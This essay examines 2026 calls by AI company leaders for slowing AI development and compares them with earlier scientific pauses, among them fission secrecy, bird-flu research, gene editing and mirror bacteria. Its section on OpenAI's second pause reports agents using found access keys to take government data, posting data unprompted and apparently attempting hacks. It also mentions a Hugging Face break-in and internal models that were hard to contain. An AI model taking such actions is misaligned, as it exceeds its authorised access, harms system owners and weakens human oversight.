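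Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time two senior people who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

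Some reports conflated these claims. The News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026) gives Hubinger's 10% as the chance of extinction by the end of the decade, but his estimate covers "the next decade", which runs to 2036. It is one person's judgement, and surveys of AI researchers have shown that such figures vary considerably with the wording of the question. Still, he holds this view while leading the work meant to prevent extinction.

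The following weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had argued for years for a middle way, in which Anthropic would build carefully, succeed commercially and push its competitors to be safer, but he now thought more was needed. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he expected progress would still feel fast. He had changed his mind partly because AI had advanced so quickly since about the start of the summer.

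Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, who answered questions for the article and had handled the security risks of foreign investment at the US Treasury, thought people in the industry preferred the word "pacing" to "pausing" because they were fatalistic. If they believe that somebody will eventually build a technology, an indefinite halt looks impractical, but slowing down a little might still allow time for safeguards. "Pacing" also doesn't specify a speed, so Amodei and his rivals could all support it while having quite different speeds in mind.

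### The second OpenAI pause

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching US government websites. Some had found developers' access keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

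These incidents were much milder than the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI seems to have paused more training in response. In August it specified which kinds of training it was pausing, while its September announcement covered the training of its latest models in general. OpenAI may have become more cautious, or it may have found something it hasn't explained. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

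OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. OpenAI would choose the safeguards and judge its own confidence, and it named no test that an outsider could check. By November the firm Artificial Analysis was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had either resumed training by then or finished most of that model before the pause. The exact date training restarted is unclear.

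### Did the companies act on their warnings?

On the day Pachocki's essay came out, OpenAI also published figures on how AI was speeding up its research. Its research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* and Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* both covered the two posts together. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after announcing that its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold.

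Both announcements can be true, because training usually begins with a long stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the new model may not have reached reinforcement learning yet. But the August announcement was not a promise to hold off on stronger models.

OpenAI was trying hard to start recursive self-improvement while asking the world to help slow it down, and Pachocki was open about the contradiction. He wrote that the company directs its research towards this goal because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He added that this didn't mean the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. The first of OpenAI's three stated priorities includes building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on alignment, and keeping people involved.

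Anthropic's conduct was open to similar complaints. It released Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, although the institute had reported the Mythos 5 incident only weeks earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". It also notes that Anthropic had let the institute test an earlier Mythos model in April, so the omission may not reflect a policy. Still, Anthropic was calling for industry-wide verification, and pre-release testing was one of the few kinds that already existed.

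Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, while Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that AI stocks fell after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. This makes the charge of doom marketing harder to sustain for September's statements than for June's.

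In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe.

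Executives at both companies answered the charge of inconsistency by arguing that more powerful models were usually better at doing what users want, though they conceded that these models' failures could have worse consequences. Pachocki thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI systems, but he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

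But their main answer in February, June and September was that a company that stops alone lets its rivals get ahead. Martin compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

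This is a strong argument against a long halt by one company, but the events of 2026 show that it doesn't rule out short pauses. Both companies paused part of their training for a few weeks that summer, without a treaty or any way of checking on each other, and both were still among the leaders at the end of the year. It helped that they paused at about the same time.

The argument also depends on who would take the lead. Favaro and Clark feared that a slowdown would let "the least cautious actors" catch up. If the lead went to OpenAI, whose chief scientist wanted the same restraint, the public might be no less safe, and the loss would fall mainly on Anthropic's investors and staff. But Coxon said many Anthropic employees believe that nobody else would be as careful, though OpenAI's staff presumably disagree. When both companies were calling for a slowdown, neither appears to have offered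 to stop competing and help the other, as OpenAI's 2018 charter had envisaged.

### Release reviews, rival bills and the Trump–Xi meeting

The US government had begun to control the release of AI models before the employees asked for its help. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar abilities.

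Nolan said these restrictions had few rules and little transparency. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The reviews also miss much of what worried the employees. They control who may use a model outside the company that made it, but automated research happens inside the company, often with models that nobody else has seen. A government could inspect every release and still learn about an intelligence explosion only when the first resulting product was ready for sale. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as staff were discussing in November, there may be no release to review.

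Members of Congress had proposed competing bills by September. The FRONTIER Act would set up a regulatory framework, and a more drastic proposal would pause advanced AI development until safety rules existed. The News International reported that neither had clear support.

President Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in the last full week of September and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This was a small step towards the international effort the employees had asked for. But Trump thought fears about AI were overblown and told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot. OpenAI paused its training that same week.

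The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case concerns harm that has already happened, so a court can decide it without settling whether AI will ever improve itself.

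## How AI research compares with physics and biology

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared with the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, and scientists have tried to hold back their own work at other times. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before and during the Second World War. Flu researchers paused some experiments in 2012, geneticists asked one another not to create gene-edited babies, and biologists are now trying to stop anyone from building a mirror-image bacterium.

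### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start that it would lead to bombs. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would never work and considered secrecy alien to science, as the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

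In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Seventy years later, most of the AAAI panel took Fermi's side in a similar disagreement about AI.

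By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication because the majority wanted to. Szilard and his friends then cabled Paris, asking the French to do the same. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them yet. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

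Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate news report made them think Americans had already published their main result. The plan collapsed, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it helped persuade scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

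The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, lists Fermi among the campaigners for secrecy and attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter in an American journal. Weart's version is more convincing because it draws on interviews and the participants' private papers.

A second attempt to restrict publication on fission succeeded the following year. When Szilard asked a government committee for help in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his own paper on nuclear reactors. In June two physicists at Berkeley published an essential step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send him sensitive papers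 before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. According to Smyth, the arrangement was entirely voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945.

Secrecy probably made a difference. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and he kept the measurement secret only after a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. But the physicists who stopped publishing carried on with their research, and some of them went on to build the bomb. Their decision in 1940 is therefore a poor precedent for halting dangerous work, though a better one for withholding a laboratory's results.

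### Bird flu, 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately made a hybrid virus that also spread between ferrets. That December a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of the two teams' papers.

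On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on any work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the transmissible viruses they already had. They wanted to give governments and other organisations time to discuss the research. The pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, the advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and both came out in full by June.

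In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. Scientists with American funding had to wait until officials issued new criteria the next month. Nobody is known to have broken the pause.

Pausing showed real restraint, although the researchers had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and public anger was threatening their future work. Fouchier and his colleagues chose how long that pause lasted, but they had no say in the US government's decision in October 2014 to halt new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The halt lasted until December 2017.

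### Heritable gene editing, 2015 to 2018

CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at chosen points, made it much easier to alter a human embryo's genes in ways that the resulting child could pass on. Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, held a meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015, modelled on the one in 1975, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. That April the participants published what *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) describes as a call for a worldwide moratorium on such changes. Later that month Chinese researchers reported that they had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

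That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with heritable editing until scientists had better assessed the risks and there was "broad societal consensus" on any proposed change. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) notes that this amounted to a moratorium. But nobody said how to measure a societal consensus or who would announce it, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence doesn't say either.

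In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had heard about his plans and some had objected in private, but none had warned the public. He made the announcement just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. The organisers condemned the experiment and repeated that it was irresponsible to go ahead, but they also called for work on a responsible route to clinical use.

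The Chinese government was harsher. Doudna said in remarks published by the Berggruen Institute that officials closed He's laboratory, cancelled his funding and imprisoned him, which showed others not to follow him. He served a three-year sentence for practising medicine illegally.

In 2019 Paul Berg, two of the pioneers of CRISPR and 15 others asked governments to declare a fixed-term moratorium on heritable gene editing. Governments have not agreed on one, and people have started to question the taboo. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society's page for *Taking responsibility* listed a South African meeting on whether heritable editing could become acceptable.

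### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, and biologists think it would take another 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. They reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so might fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread like an invasive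 species and infect people, animals and plants. Most of the 38 scientists had doubted the danger at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves.

They rejected the use of weakened bacteria, the remedy that had helped to end the 1974 moratorium, because once anyone had built a weakened mirror bacterium, someone else could fairly easily remove its weaknesses. They recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and wanted funders to refuse to pay for it. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules, some of which make useful drugs, could continue.

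Scientists had real projects to give up. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 for work on designing and building mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders had supported related research. In 2025, two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted.

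That February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar. They said nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Experts at a June meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris reached a similar conclusion, and further meetings followed in Manchester and Washington. In March 2026, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. According to the United Nations University, the board wants a global forum to define red lines.

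These efforts had not produced a formal moratorium by February 2026, although UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed, because he thought a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life was a simple thing to ask.

Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also thinks that several common antibiotics would still work and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. The evidence on immunity is mixed, but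 the biologists who stopped work in 1974 had little more evidence than this. Fady's centre is paying for experiments that might settle the question without building anything close to a mirror bacterium.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Who asked | What stopped | How long | Who defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Signs that uranium might sustain a chain reaction | Szilard and a few other émigrés | Publication by the Columbia group | A few weeks | Joliot's team, which had never agreed |
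| Fission, 1940 | War, and a revealing paper from Berkeley | Szilard, then Breit | Publication of sensitive American results | Until the end of the war | Nobody known |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Plans to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria | Berg and ten colleagues | Two types of experiment | Seven months for most of the work | Nobody, according to Berg |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Viruses that spread through the air between ferrets | 39 flu researchers | Work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | One year | Nobody known |
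| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | CRISPR | Doudna's group, then the Washington summit | Pregnancies with edited embryos | No end date | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A study of the risks | 38 scientists | Projects to create mirror organisms | Two years so far | Nobody known |
| GPT-2, 2019 | A model that wrote fluent text | OpenAI itself | Release of the full model | Nine months | Two outsiders, who released a copy |
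| Pause letter, 2023 | GPT-4 | The Future of Life Institute | Nothing | No time at all | No company had agreed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Models that broke into real computers | The companies themselves | Some training, mostly reinforcement learning | Weeks | There was no joint promise to break |

Requests to stop research worked best when they came from the people who would have to stop. Berg, Fouchier and some of the mirror-life scientists were giving up their own experiments, so colleagues could see that they were serious. Szilard failed to persuade Joliot, who told him that the proposal was reasonable but too late. Joliot might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. The 2023 pause letter came mostly from outsiders. In the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, the companies also stopped their own work, although neither asked its rivals to do the same.

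### Funders and the number of laboratories

In October 2026, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, Fountain asked on the American broadcaster NPR whether they could follow the gene scientists' example. One reason to doubt that they could is that the biologists depended on a public funder, NIH, which had power over most recombinant DNA laboratories and both bird flu laboratories because it funded them. He Jiankui's case seems to confirm this, since Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and evaded supervision. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want faster progress.

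But these halts did not begin with a funder. The biologists stopped in July 1974, before NIH had set up its advisory committee. In 1940 the US government left censorship to the physicists, and Breit got his power from journal editors, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal's office. The successful cases all had a gatekeeper, such as a funder or an editor. For the largest AI models, the gatekeeper could be the few companies that make advanced chips, though they earn more when AI development doesn't slow down.

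The number of laboratories only partly explains whether scientists' attempts at restraint succeed. Some cases suggest that small numbers help. The two laboratories that had made the transmissible flu viruses both agreed to stop, while thousands could use CRISPR and one scientist broke the consensus. But in early 1939 only the teams in New York and Paris were doing the crucial experiment on fission neutrons, and one refusal still ruined the plan. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they have never agreed on a joint pause.

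### How clearly anyone can specify the hazard

Berg and his colleagues described the experiments they wanted to defer in two short paragraphs, and the flu researchers did so in about a sentence. Drafters of AI appeals have had much more trouble defining the work they want to restrict. Their attempts include "more powerful than GPT-4" in 2023 and the various red lines on self-improvement, which leave people arguing about how much a human must contribute.

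Heritable editing counts against this explanation, because the line was very clear and He Jiankui crossed it anyway. Still, the clear line made it obvious what he had done, and the Chinese government could punish him without a long argument about definitions.

The mirror-life scientists have a clear end point to avoid, a living mirror bacterium, but disagree about how far short of it research should stop. Much of the dispute concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome assembles a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make it easier both to manufacture drugs and to build a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not draw the line "just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would leave the world at risk. Participants in a US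 National Academies workshop suggested that mapping the technologies that lead to mirror life might help identify clear lines.

AI researchers face a similar but harder problem with automated research. Biologists can list the parts a mirror cell needs, but nobody has a comparable list for an intelligence explosion, and companies already sell the intermediate steps as products.

### What scientists lose by stopping

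Many people expect academics to find restraint easier than companies do. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. The history of recombinant DNA research supports this advice, since the moratorium came before there was much of an industry to object, and by 2000 commercial interests had made another one look doubtful.

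Academics also have a lot to lose. Joliot worried about credit as well as industry, and Szilard thought young physicists who withheld papers deserved extra pay because they had not yet established their reputations. He Jiankui had started companies, but he seems to have wanted fame at least as much as money. Commercial interest can also favor a pause, as it did in 2026 when two companies stopped some training for a few weeks to fix a fault.

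How much researchers have to give up seems to matter more than what kind of employer they have. Mirror bacteria are the easiest to give up. Oehm called them "not very useful, but very dangerous", and chemists can make the valuable mirror molecules without them. A scientist who stops pursuing them gives up a goal that was at least ten years away. For an AI company, the dangerous system and the useful one may be the same model. OpenAI, for instance, wants its automated researcher to work on safety too.

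### Rivalry between countries, and checking for cheats

Governments often cite foreign rivals as a reason not to slow down. Rivalry can also make scientists more careful, as it did in fission research. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Fear of Germany persuaded physicists to hide their results, but it also gave them a reason to work faster. A similar fear of China could lead American AI companies to share less without slowing down.

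Scientists from the United States and China signed the 2024 warning about mirror life despite poor relations between their countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is preparing recommendations for governments, includes several Chinese scientists and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated a nuclear arms treaty with Russia for the United States. Rivalry therefore doesn't rule out joint restraint. But no country could expect to survive using mirror bacteria as a weapon, whereas the American and Chinese governments both think AI will make them stronger.

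Checking compliance looks like a serious obstacle for AI. No inspectors enforced the pauses of 1974 and 2012, but they may not have been needed, because academic scientists get most of their reward from publishing. Anyone who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had to disclose it to get credit. He Jiankui evaded every check until he announced his results, and then he lost his laboratory and was imprisoned. A company, by contrast, can run a secret model inside its own data centres, let it improve the next model, and make money from the result without ever describing how it was built.

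Mirror-life scientists can't rely on publication either if the person they fear is a terrorist. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a way to detect mirror organisms that British researchers proposed in November 2026. The researchers would add fluorescent probes to a sample and measure which way the emitted light twists. They haven't tested the method yet, but they can start with ordinary cells, so nobody has to build a mirror organism first. People who want to verify limits on automated AI research are at a similarly early stage, though the research they want to monitor is already under way.

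### Was the 1975 meeting a good model?

All these comparisons assume that the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set a good example. Many of the meeting's leaders had doubts by the time of their reunion in 2000. The lawyer who convened the reunion reported, in an essay excerpted as Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that they agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately limited it to safety. Scientists chose that agenda, and public interest groups took no part, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* points out.

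Doudna's group followed this model in 2015, when heritable editing raised the kind of question that the earlier meeting had put aside. Its members called themselves "interested stakeholders", and Hurlbut was among those who questioned the precedent. Scientists have special knowledge of whether an edited embryo is likely to be healthy, but they have no special knowledge of whether parents should be allowed to choose their descendants' genes.

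The public eventually got a say on recombinant DNA in at least one place. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most of them without scientific training. The panel questioned experts for several months, then recommended allowing the work with a few precautions beyond those NIH required. This is some evidence, though from only one city, against the fear that public involvement leads to bans.

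The critics are right about what the 1975 meeting left out, but its narrow agenda helps explain why it got results. In three and a half days, about 150 scientists could agree on how to contain a bacterium, but not on the future of human genetics. In AI, the Asilomar Principles of 2017 ranged from research funding to superintelligence and did not restrain anyone. An agreement on one kind of training run might achieve more, provided that somebody else dealt with jobs, weapons and the concentration of power.

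The organisers of the mirror-life meetings have tried to learn from the criticism. The Institut Pasteur said scientists must not decide alone how to pursue the research, and it wanted citizens to take part. But the second day of its 2025 conference consisted of workshops for invited experts.

### Asilomar again, April 2026

On 8 and 9 April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry met at Asilomar to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, had invited them. Herzog, Berke and colleagues called the setting fitting because it is associated with efforts to govern powerful technologies (*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026).

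The day before the meeting opened, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Herzog and colleagues, who organised the meeting, thought such decisions were not enough. They wrote that AI companies usually learn about serious risks long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. They proposed a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need limits.

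The meeting led to seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Under the principles, people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and be able to override an AI system's advice, even under severe time pressure. Developers should assess new capabilities before releasing them and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Other principles cover disinformation, attacks on nuclear and biological facilities, and the use of AI to check that countries keep their promises.

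The organisers of the 2026 meeting adopted the principles themselves after hearing the discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how many participants would have supported each one. By contrast, the biologists voted on their statement in 1975, and the AI researchers answered a poll in 2017.

Berke and colleagues addressed the question of weapons, which the biologists had avoided. But they did not call for a halt to research or mention AI systems that improve themselves. A company could automate all of its research and still follow all seven principles, as long as it assessed the resulting models for nuclear and biological dangers before releasing them.
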